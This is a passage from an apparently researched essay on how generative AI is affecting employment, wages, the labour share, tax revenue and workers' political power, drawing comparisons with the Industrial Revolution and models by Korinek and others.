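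The Danish comparison could also miss effects because about 40% of workers at the other workplaces used chatbots even though their employers did nothing to promote them. Most importantly, the Danish records end in December 2024. AI has become far more capable since then, and the American shortfall has kept growing. The Danish study is still good evidence that chatbots had not changed pay much in their first two years.

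### Layoffs and the reasons employers give

American unemployment fell to a low 4.0% in November 2026, even though employers cut 6,000 jobs that month. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, points out that the rate fell because about 178,000 people left the workforce, and people who aren't looking for work don't count as unemployed. The rate therefore leaves out graduates who give up looking for a first job, much as wage records left out spinners without work.

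Companies also blame few layoffs on AI. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 such layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). That is about 5,000 a month. A government survey found that 7.4 million Americans lost their jobs to closures and cutbacks between 2023 and 2025, or more than 200,000 a month. If employers' explanations are right, AI accounts for 2% or 3% of such losses.

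Announced job cuts may not be a reliable measure of AI's early effects. Employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 announced cuts in May 2026 and for only 1,265 in October. AI did not become less useful over the summer, so the figures must depend partly on when large companies happen to announce cuts and how they explain them. One company might rather tell investors that it is adopting AI than that its sales are weak. Another might avoid mentioning AI for fear of bad publicity.

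The count also leaves out jobs that companies decide not to fill, which is where the payroll study finds the effect. Goldman's own estimate, from a model meant to include such jobs, was a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June. Some companies may also be cutting staff to pay for AI equipment, whether or not the equipment can do the work. AI would then have caused the layoffs without a displacement effect, since no machine took over the tasks.

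Goldman thinks AI is holding back employment in customer service, marketing, graphic design and some technology jobs. The outlook for call centres abroad is less clear. Fortune (2026) described research showing that an automatic translation feature on eBay had raised international exports by 17.5%, and quoted an economist who thought AI could similarly make it easier to trade labour across language barriers. Others think AI's weaknesses will keep call centres in business.

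### Which earlier workers had a similar experience?

The hiring figures for AI look most like those for robots in Germany and for Victorian bootmaking, where most established workers kept their jobs while fewer young people entered the trade.

Older workers who do lose AI-exposed jobs have had trouble finding new ones. Goldman found that people displaced from these jobs since 2025 took about a month longer to find work than other displaced workers, and were about 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later. The delay in returning to full-time work was about five weeks for people aged 35 and over and three weeks for younger people. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that these effects are similar in size to those of earlier technologies since 1979. But Goldman classified people by the job they had lost, so some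 of them probably lost it for reasons unrelated to AI.

Handloom weavers' pay, by contrast, collapsed while their numbers were still growing, because anyone could join the trade. Modern employers decide how many people to hire and rarely cut salaries, so when demand for beginners falls, hiring drops first, though pay could fall later.

The effect on young people also depends on whether they find other work. After American cities switched to dial telephones, young women's overall employment hardly changed. In the ADP records, by contrast, growth in jobs less exposed to AI has not quite made up for young workers' losses in more exposed ones. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds was about 2% lower in June 2026 than in November 2022, while employment in every older group had grown. Some of the missing workers may have joined small or new firms, which the records largely leave out.

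### Profits, wages and the labour share

American workers' share of income was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since official records began, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. A broader measure, the pay and benefits of all employees as a share of gross domestic income, fell to 49.6% in the third quarter. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) notes that 2026 may become the only year since 1929 with a figure below half. This broader measure is lower than the Bureau's partly because it does not count the work of the self-employed.

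Most of this decline happened before AI could have caused it. The share was between 60% and 65% for decades after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001, according to a Federal Reserve official's speech described in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). In the Bureau's current figures, it has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*). The latest figure is therefore only slightly below the recent range.

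Profits have a similar history. After-tax profits rose from 5.8% of GDP in 2000 to 10.7% at the end of 2024 and 12.2% in the third quarter of 2026, by the calculations of the economist Dean Baker. More than three-quarters of the increase had come by the end of 2024. Baker (2026), in *Surprise! Profit Share Hits Another Record High*, also shows how the gains since 2019 differ between industries:

| Industry | Rise in profits, 2019 to second quarter of 2026 |
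|---|---|
| Fossil fuels | 590% |
| Computers and electronics | 303% |
| Chemicals, including drugs | 292% |
| Information | 270% |
| Food processing | 47.5% |
| GDP, for comparison | 53.5% |

The boom in AI equipment has presumably helped computer makers, but it can't explain why fossil fuel profits grew twice as fast.

If AI had lowered the labour share in the way the task model describes, it would also be raising output per worker by now. American productivity has grown surprisingly fast, but *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the gains so far predate AI.

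Real wages fell in the year to November 2026, as hourly pay grew by 3% and prices rose by 3.7%, while profits were at a record high. This is only weak evidence of a resemblance to the early Industrial Revolution, because the stagnation in real wages then, known as Engels' pause, lasted for decades, and a single year of high inflation can have many causes.

The parallel with railways is closer. American investment in AI hardware in 2026 was running $697 billion above its 2022 level, a difference equal to 2.1% of GDP. Railway investment peaked at 2.6% of American GDP in 1854, according to the White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence*. Both booms created construction jobs before the technology had much effect on other jobs. Goldman estimates that construction employment linked to data centres is 319,000 above trend. That is more than all the layoffs attributed to AI, although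 the two numbers measure different things and the construction jobs are temporary.

Evidence on wealth is less direct. Baker notes that share prices are near a record high relative to profits. Since rich households own most shares, the gap in wealth has probably widened. Expectations about AI are only one reason for high share prices, but if those expectations prove wrong, some of the new wealth will disappear.

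### Does AI narrow pay gaps within an occupation?

AI might make pay within an occupation more equal, because it often helps beginners most. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied customer support agents who received suggestions from an AI assistant. The agents resolved 15% more problems an hour on average, and newer and less skilled agents improved the most. The best agents worked slightly faster but gave slightly worse answers.

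So far, smaller gaps in performance have not led to smaller gaps in pay. Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on earnings in any of the 11 occupations they studied. In the American payroll records, starting pay for young people was unrelated to AI exposure, but starting pay for older people rose modestly faster in exposed jobs.

An AI assistant that makes beginners more productive can also lead an employer to hire fewer of them if demand for the work barely grows. Pay might then become more equal among people who keep their jobs, while others never get in. Statistics on pay within an occupation would show only the more equal pay.

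### Who opposes AI, and why?

Americans are more worried about AI than you would expect from employment figures alone. *AI Is the greatest grievance machine ever* (Wooldridge, 2026) cites one poll in which 66% of voters feared AI and another in which 40% of Americans feared losing their job to technology, up from 28% two years earlier.

Expecting harm from AI seems to affect people's politics, and not only for financial reasons. Jacobs (2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India for *What is Work For?*. About a quarter of workers valued their job mainly for the pay, and they were the most in favour of redistribution. The others valued their job mainly for its purpose, the company of others or status. They showed the steepest increase in the belief that the political system is "rigged" when they expected AI to harm their industry.

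This fits Kurer's finding that routine workers turned to populists because they had lost status rather than income. It would also limit what welfare payments can achieve, since a fifth of the workers Jacobs surveyed would refuse to leave their job even for a guaranteed 120% of their salary. But the survey can't show the direction of causation, because people who already distrust politicians may also be more pessimistic about AI.

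Local opposition has been most effective against data centres. Wooldridge estimates that residents blocked or stalled 48 projects worth $156 billion in 2025. Cameron (2026) reports in *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* that 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres went against development in the November 2026 elections.

Wooldridge compares this reaction to that of the Luddites and predicts rebellions on an unprecedented scale, but so far opponents have mostly used ballots and planning rules. Threshing machines put labourers in the same village out of work, whereas people who live near data centres mostly object to the electricity and water the centres use. Their votes are therefore weak evidence of whether AI has displaced anyone.

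In national politics, people on the left and right who fight over immigration are forming alliances against AI. Wooldridge notes that the senators Bernie Sanders, on the left, and Josh Hawley, on the right, often sound alike on the threat from AI and the need to regulate it soon. Landowners and workers formed a similar alliance behind Britain's early factory laws. But fear alone can produce such alliances, so they are weak evidence that AI has already widened class gaps.

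### How long did earlier effects take to appear?

Four years without a clear effect in the national statistics would not have been unusual for an earlier technology. The dates in the table are approximate, and the table lists different kinds of effects.

| Technology | Effect | Time until it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Watt's steam engine, patented in 1769 | Largest contribution to growth in output per worker | More than 80 years |
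| Power looms, in limited use by 1813 | Number of handloom weavers begins to fall | About 20 years |
| Computers, with major investment in the 1970s and 1980s | Faster growth in productivity | 10–20 years |
| Industrial robots in the US, from 1993 | Loss of about a third of 1% of jobs | 14 years |
| Generative AI, after ChatGPT's release in 2022 | Fewer young people in exposed jobs | Less than 3 years |

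AI's effect on young workers appeared quickly, partly because researchers can now check millions of payroll records every month. With similar records, an economist in 1815 would have noticed weavers' pay falling long before the number of weavers began to drop. Computers are a better comparison for AI's effect on national figures. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and the productivity gains came in the following decade.

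One reason for such delays is that machines usually take over tasks before whole jobs. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would soon read scans better than they did. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) points out that he was largely right about the technology. American regulators have cleared more than 500 AI products for medical imaging. But radiologists also weigh a patient's history and decide what is urgent. Because that work remains and an ageing population needs more scans, hospitals are now short of radiologists.

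Handloom weavers were once in the same position as radiologists are now. Spinning machines made weavers' work more valuable for about 20 years, until the power loom arrived. The shortage of radiologists therefore shows that AI can't yet do the rest of their job, but it is weak evidence about what will happen once AI can do that too.

AI could show up in the national figures sooner than computers did, because employers are adopting it fast. By late 2026, 25% of American workplaces used it, and another 28% expected to within six months. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that in August Goldman described AI's effects on employment as "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers", but by late October it saw them spreading to finance, telecommunications and administrative services.

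The next recession may be a better test of AI's effect on jobs than the past four years. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, reports Goldman's finding that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns. If they do so again, much of AI's effect could appear within a few months, when it will also be hardest to tell apart from the effect of the recession.

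## Would the historical pattern hold if AI could do most human work?

Workers recovered from earlier waves of mechanisation partly because machines left plenty of work for people to do. Employers needed people for new tasks, young people had time to enter growing trades, workers gained the power to bargain and vote, and governments could tax wages to fund schools and pensions. AI that could do most human work might remove any of these conditions.

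Some think tanks believe that such fears rest on bad history. In *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI*, Robert Atkinson (2025) argues that British workers did not wait fifty years to benefit from machines, and that competition forced factory owners to pass on their savings through lower prices. The Cato Institute's *The AI Tax Movement Is Built on a Myth* puts the American labour share at around 70% for almost a century, but the official series, which measures labour income differently, is at a record low.

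Atkinson's claim about Britain is well supported, since Crafts also found no long decline in the labour share. But this history is weak evidence about machines that could do almost anything, because earlier machines did only specific tasks such as spinning, weaving or welding. If workers had fared badly, that would be equally weak evidence that AI must lower wages.

The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* uses the Industrial Revolution to examine whether countries that lead in AI will pull ahead of the rest, as industrialising countries once did. This is a different question from whether class gaps will widen, because a country could pull ahead while its workers fell behind its owners of capital.

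### Would labour still be scarce?

The economist Anton Korinek argues in his lecture *The Economics of Transformative AI* that AI could reverse what the Industrial Revolution did for workers. In farming societies, land was the scarce resource, so an extra worker produced barely enough to live on. Industry made land less important. Technology and the number of machines then grew faster than the population, which made workers scarce and raised living standards in rich countries about twentyfold. AI could end that scarcity, because firms can build more computers and robots whenever they need more work done. If a machine can do a worker's job, the worker can't charge much more than the machine costs.

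Korinek doesn't expect wages to fall steadily. In his simulation with Donghyun Suh, wages rise as machines take over more tasks, then collapse once machines can do about 80% of them. A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose making one unit of output takes 100 tasks, and each task takes a day's work by either a person or a machine. The economy has 100 workers. Whichever is scarce, workers or machines, receives the gains.

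| Tasks machines can do | Number of machines | Output per day | Wage (start = 1) | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 50% | 400 | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| 79% | 400 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 100% |
| 90% | 400 | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| 90% | 1,500 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 100% | 1,500 | 16 | 1 | 6% |

When machines can do half the tasks, workers can concentrate on the other half, and output doubles. Most of the 400 machines stand idle, so their owners can charge almost nothing for them and workers receive the whole gain. When machines can do 90% of the tasks, 400 are too few to do them all, so some workers have to do the same tasks as machines. A worker's labor is then worth only as much as a machine's, and the wage falls back to where it started. Building more machines makes workers scarce again and raises the wage, but not once machines can do every task.

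In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation and capital accumulation. If automation is slow enough, wages may rise forever. Their 80% threshold depends on the numbers they chose, so it is not a forecast. But if wages can rise for years before collapsing, rising wages during the early spread of AI would not show that workers were safe.

Wages could also end up lower than they started, because machines may keep getting cheaper to make and run. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* argues that in the long run the scarce resources would be land and energy, which people need for food, as land was before industrialization. Epoch AI accepts that technological progress could keep wages stable or raise them for some time.

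Full automation also requires capable robots. Korinek estimates that only 10–20% of the economy consists of purely cognitive work. If AI could do all of that work but robots lagged behind, employers would still need people for most other jobs. In that case, office workers could lose heavily while electricians and nurses gained.

### Would there be new tasks for people?

The labour economist David Autor expects AI to create new kinds of expertise and specialties. Libertas quotes him as saying that "tools generally aren't substitutes for expertise but rather levers for its application". For example, a nurse with a good diagnostic tool might take on decisions that only doctors make now.

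History supports the view that technology creates new kinds of work as it destroys old jobs. New tasks became more important from the later nineteenth century and pushed up wages, according to the IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025). The Wire's *What Happens to the Weavers?* illustrates the optimists' case with cars, which put carriage makers and stable owners out of business but also led to motels and drive-in cinemas. Few people in the age of carriages could have predicted those jobs, so our inability to name future jobs is not evidence that there won't be any.

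A new task helps workers only if people can do it better or more cheaply than machines. The IMF's examples of new jobs include telephone operators, whom machines later replaced. The next generation of workers found jobs such as typing letters and serving lunch, which the dial telephone could not do. If an AI could learn new jobs as quickly as people do, it could take those jobs from the start.

Economists sometimes reply that people will always be relatively better at something, even if machines are better at everything. That is a reason to expect jobs to exist, but not to expect them to pay well. Korinek points out that employers will hire anyone at a low enough wage, and that no economic law guarantees a high one.

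The strongest case for continued good pay is that some essential work may always need people. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), workers move into whatever tasks machines can't do, where they are scarce and earn a great deal, but if there are no such tasks, labour's share of income disappears. Customers may also prefer a human teacher, carer or musician when a machine is just as capable. How much this would help depends on how many people want those jobs. Handloom weaving, for example, was well paid until too many people took it up.

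If AI replaces only some kinds of work, gaps among workers could widen long before labour as a whole becomes abundant. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models three groups of workers. Wages fall for people whose work AI can do, such as translators and routine programmers. Wages grow in line with the economy for people whom AI helps but doesn't replace, such as doctors and teachers, and faster than that for the engineers and researchers who build AI. Since total output rises, a tax on the third group could compensate the first and still leave everyone better off. However, the competitive version of the model can't show whether owners would gain more than workers, because all income in it goes to workers.

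### Would people have time to adapt?

Even if new work appears, people need time to move into it. Suppose that 3% of a trade's workers leave each year through age or death. If AI halved the number of jobs in the trade over five years, only 14% of the workers would have left this way, and more than a third of the original workforce would have to find other work.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that the change will be gradual. He compares AI to electricity, which took time to be developed into useful products and then to spread. He accepts that AI could transform the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did and that future jobs will be radically different, but he argues that nothing an AI company achieves in the laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. He sees AI that repeatedly improves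 itself as a possible exception to the gradual pattern, though he doubts that even this would end work overnight.

Rapid change in the job market has not always harmed workers. The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse* notes that in an era many people remember for rising wages, the share of jobs shifting between industries or occupations was at times more than twice today's level. Growing industries probably needed the workers that shrinking ones let go.

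People may have less time to adapt to AI than they had to adapt to electricity. Firms can often use AI on computers they already own, without building new factories. The White House reports that many measures of AI investment, performance and adoption double every few months. Young people did most of the adapting in several earlier cases, but employers now seem to be hiring fewer of them for jobs exposed to AI. Anyone starting a long course of training has to guess what AI will be able to do by the time they finish.

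A slow transition helps only if it leads to work that people can still do. Korinek simulated full automation over 5 years and over 20, and wages eventually collapsed in both cases. The gradual change Narayanan describes would therefore solve the retraining problem but would not by itself keep labour scarce.

### What happens to a state that taxes wages?

Early industrial governments did not depend much on wages for their revenue. The United States relied mainly on tariffs and taxes on particular goods because officials could collect them at ports and distilleries (Tax Foundation commentary in Fortune, 2026). A government funded this way lost little revenue directly when the weavers lost pay.

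Modern governments are more exposed. The OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025) shows that taxes averaged 33.7% of GDP across member countries in 2023. Personal income tax provided 23.7% of that revenue, social security contributions 25.5% and corporate income tax 11.9%. The table below shows what would happen to such a budget if the labour share fell from 60% while tax rates and total output stayed the same. It assumes that income tax and social contributions shrink in proportion to labour income, and that corporate tax grows in proportion to capital income.

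| Revenue as a share of GDP | Labour share 60% | 50% | 30% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income tax and social contributions | 16.6% | 13.8% | 8.3% | 2.8% |
| Corporate income tax | 4.0% | 5.0% | 7.0% | 9.0% |
| Taxes on consumption, property and other things | 13.1% | 13.1% | 13.1% | 13.1% |
| Total | 33.7% | 31.9% | 28.4% | 24.9% |

If the labour share halved, the government would lose 5.3% of GDP in revenue, and output would have to grow by 19% for the government to collect as much as before. Lost revenue would be the smaller part of the problem, because workers would lose 30% of GDP, nearly six times as much. Many more people would then need help from a government with less to spend.

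The calculation overstates the loss in one respect, because some personal income tax falls on pensions and investments rather than wages. But it also leaves out a probable fall in consumption tax revenue, since owners save more of their income than workers do. The share of tax revenue that comes from income tax and social contributions also varies by country. It is 65% in Germany and 64% in the United States, but only 15% in Chile.

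ITIF, the think tank that published Atkinson's article, considers a collapse of the tax base unrealistic. In its model, tax revenue would drop below the previous year's level only if the American labour share fell from 57% to 52% in a single year (*Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation*, 2026). For revenue to keep falling for a decade, the share would have to reach about 21%. ITIF adds that the share has fallen by an average of only 0.1% a year over the past 73 years.

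These thresholds seem to depend on very fast growth. If revenue moves in proportion to labour income, they imply economic growth of about 10% a year, since 57 divided by 1.1 is about 52. With growth of 4%, the labour share would have to fall only to about 55% in the first year, or to 38.5% over ten years, for revenue to fall. Governments also need more than stable revenue, because the cost of pensions and health care tends to grow with the economy. ITIF is right that growth can offset a gradual decline in the labour share, but its argument is much weaker if AI can do most work, because the past 73 years include nothing similar.

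AI could help the US federal budget over the next few years if it brings rapid growth, but by less than the growth alone would suggest. TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026) summarises estimates by Iselin and Nunn that rapid AI growth could add up to $216 billion, or 3.3%, to federal revenue by 2030. The gain would be about twice as large if labour's share of income didn't fall.

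How governments tax capital may matter more than whether they tax AI. The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* describes a model in which US debt keeps rising relative to the economy in every AI scenario. Debt rises least when AI displaces workers and the savings go to people at the top, even though the government taxes capital income lightly. If the government taxed those gains at ordinary rates, debt would fall below its current share of GDP. On these estimates, job losses could be disastrous for workers without making the government's debt problem worse.

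Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, recommend moving from taxes on wages to taxes on consumption. A steady consumption tax reaches owners as well as workers because it takes a share of whatever they spend, including what they spend from existing wealth. If AI systems eventually used most of the economy's resources to expand themselves, human consumption would be only a small part of the economy. The government would then have to tax the systems' capital directly, at a rate Korinek and Lockwood put at around 4% a year.

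States have made changes of this size before, but slowly. Value added tax, which applies to most goods and services, rose from 0.7% of GDP in the average OECD country in 1965 to 5.1% in 1990. Governments are not yet moving away from taxing wages. The OECD (2025) reports that in 2024, personal income tax revenue rose as a share of GDP in 28 of the 36 countries with figures, as governments raised effective tax rates on labour. Korinek and Lockwood also suggest that governments buy shares in AI companies early, through public investment funds. The public would then receive some of the profits if income shifted from workers to owners.

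### Would a tax on AI use fill the gap?

Language models process text in small pieces called tokens, and AI companies often charge by the token. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes taxing these sales. With a 10% tax, an AI company would owe 10 cents for every dollar of tokens it sold. The country where the customer lives would collect the tax, so countries without AI companies would benefit too.

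A token tax would be difficult to enforce. Computing providers would check how many tokens an AI company had sold, and auditors could charge a standard amount if the count looked too low. Irwin and colleagues admit that reliable methods for these checks don't exist yet. A business could also avoid the tax by running a freely available model on its own computers. The US might threaten tariffs against countries that introduced the tax, as it did when European governments taxed digital services.

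A bigger problem is that the tax would exempt firms, which do most of the hiring. Irwin and colleagues want to tax only final consumers, as Korinek and Lockwood recommend, so that the tax doesn't discourage firms from investing. A company that replaced its call centre with AI would therefore pay nothing, while a student using a chatbot at home would pay. One reason Irwin and colleagues give for the tax is to offset the tax advantage of machines over workers, but a tax that exempts firms would do little to offset it.

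Taxing businesses as well would correct this, but it would make useful technology more expensive. ITIF compares it to taxing tractors during the mechanisation of farming, and argues that small firms would suffer most. Some supporters of AI taxes see higher costs as an advantage. Simon Johnson has called a tax on computing power a sensible way to slow automation, according to the Cato Institute (2026). That could give workers more time, but the more a tax discourages AI, the less money it raises.

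It would also be hard to raise enough revenue with a token tax. To replace the revenue lost when the labour share halves, which is 5.3% of GDP, a 10% tax would need taxable spending on tokens equal to 53% of GDP. If competition made AI cheaper, revenue would fall even if AI did just as much work. A token tax on consumers could be a useful addition in a country without a general consumption tax, such as the US, but it can't replace taxes on wages.

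### Would workers keep their political power?

A strike puts pressure on employers by stopping production, and on a government that depends on taxing wages by reducing its revenue. If AI did most of the work, a strike would cost both much less.

Irwin and colleagues compare a future in which AI does most human work to oil states such as Venezuela and Saudi Arabia, where the government earns most of its income from oil and has less reason to look after its citizens. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) calls the same idea the "intelligence curse", in which owners produce wealth by renting AI workers and no longer need human ones.

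Norway is an exception. Corporate taxes, largely on oil and gas, brought in 28.8% of its tax revenue in 2023, more than twice the OECD average, yet it is a stable democracy with a generous welfare state. It had free elections and strong unions long before it found oil, so a new source of wealth may do less political damage where citizens already have power. But Norway is only a partial test, because it still gets 45% of its tax revenue from income tax and social contributions, and its employers need workers.

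The right to vote is also somewhat reassuring because, as Acemoglu and Robinson argue, it outlasts the threat that won it. Voters today don't need to be useful to their employers to elect a government that taxes AI profits. But owners with enormous wealth could buy political influence, or a government with automated police and soldiers could have less to fear from ignoring an election.

People would probably resist before AI could do most human work. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises scenarios in which AI slowly takes over and society hardly reacts, citing the Luddites and the Swing rioters as evidence that people fight back. But the army defeated both groups, so their history is better evidence that displaced workers resist than that they win.

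Researchers disagree about whether AI would unite workers. Carlos Felipe Balcazar argues in *AI taking your job isn't the only problem, it's dividing workers too* that AI will help some workers and harm others, so they won't unite. For example, an American production-line assembler earns about 70% as much as a machine specialist. The assembler has reason to protest against automation, while the specialist gains from it and would lose pay by striking. Balcazar thinks the Luddites were more united because machines made many workers' skills obsolete at once, and few could retrain.

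Jedlička expects displaced workers to organise better than in the past because many are now skilled professionals. For instance, Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. But the studios still needed writers, so the strike is weak evidence about workers whom employers no longer need.

Technology has divided workers before, as when the machines that put hand spinners out of work helped handloom weavers prosper. Balcazar's argument fits a period when AI replaces some workers and helps others. If AI could do nearly everyone's job, the machine specialist would have as much reason to protest as the assembler. Workers would have more in common but less power to strike, and their influence would depend mainly on votes and public protest.

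### Are today's institutions enough to change the outcome?

In *Why are we still arguing about the industrial revolution?*, a June 2026 Financial Times column, Sarah O'Connor doubts that we can learn much about AI from wages in early industrial Britain. Britain then had no universal suffrage, legal trade unions or modern welfare state, so she sees no reason for wages to follow the same path now. She also argues that wage figures leave out much of what people fought over, including health, child labour and independence.

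Her objection is strong against anyone who expects another Engels' pause simply because there may have been one before. People who lose their jobs in rich countries today can usually claim unemployment insurance, which the handloom weavers never had. German unions seem to have softened the effects of robots, and French institutions protected the wages of low-paid workers in the 1980s.

But the vote, legal unions and a welfare state don't guarantee that workers will share the gains. Americans had all three after 1980, yet the real pay of the least-educated men fell. These institutions also developed while employers needed workers and wages were an important source of tax revenue. If AI leaves plenty of work for people, they are a good reason to expect a better outcome than in early Britain. If it doesn't, they would have to survive without the conditions that helped them grow.
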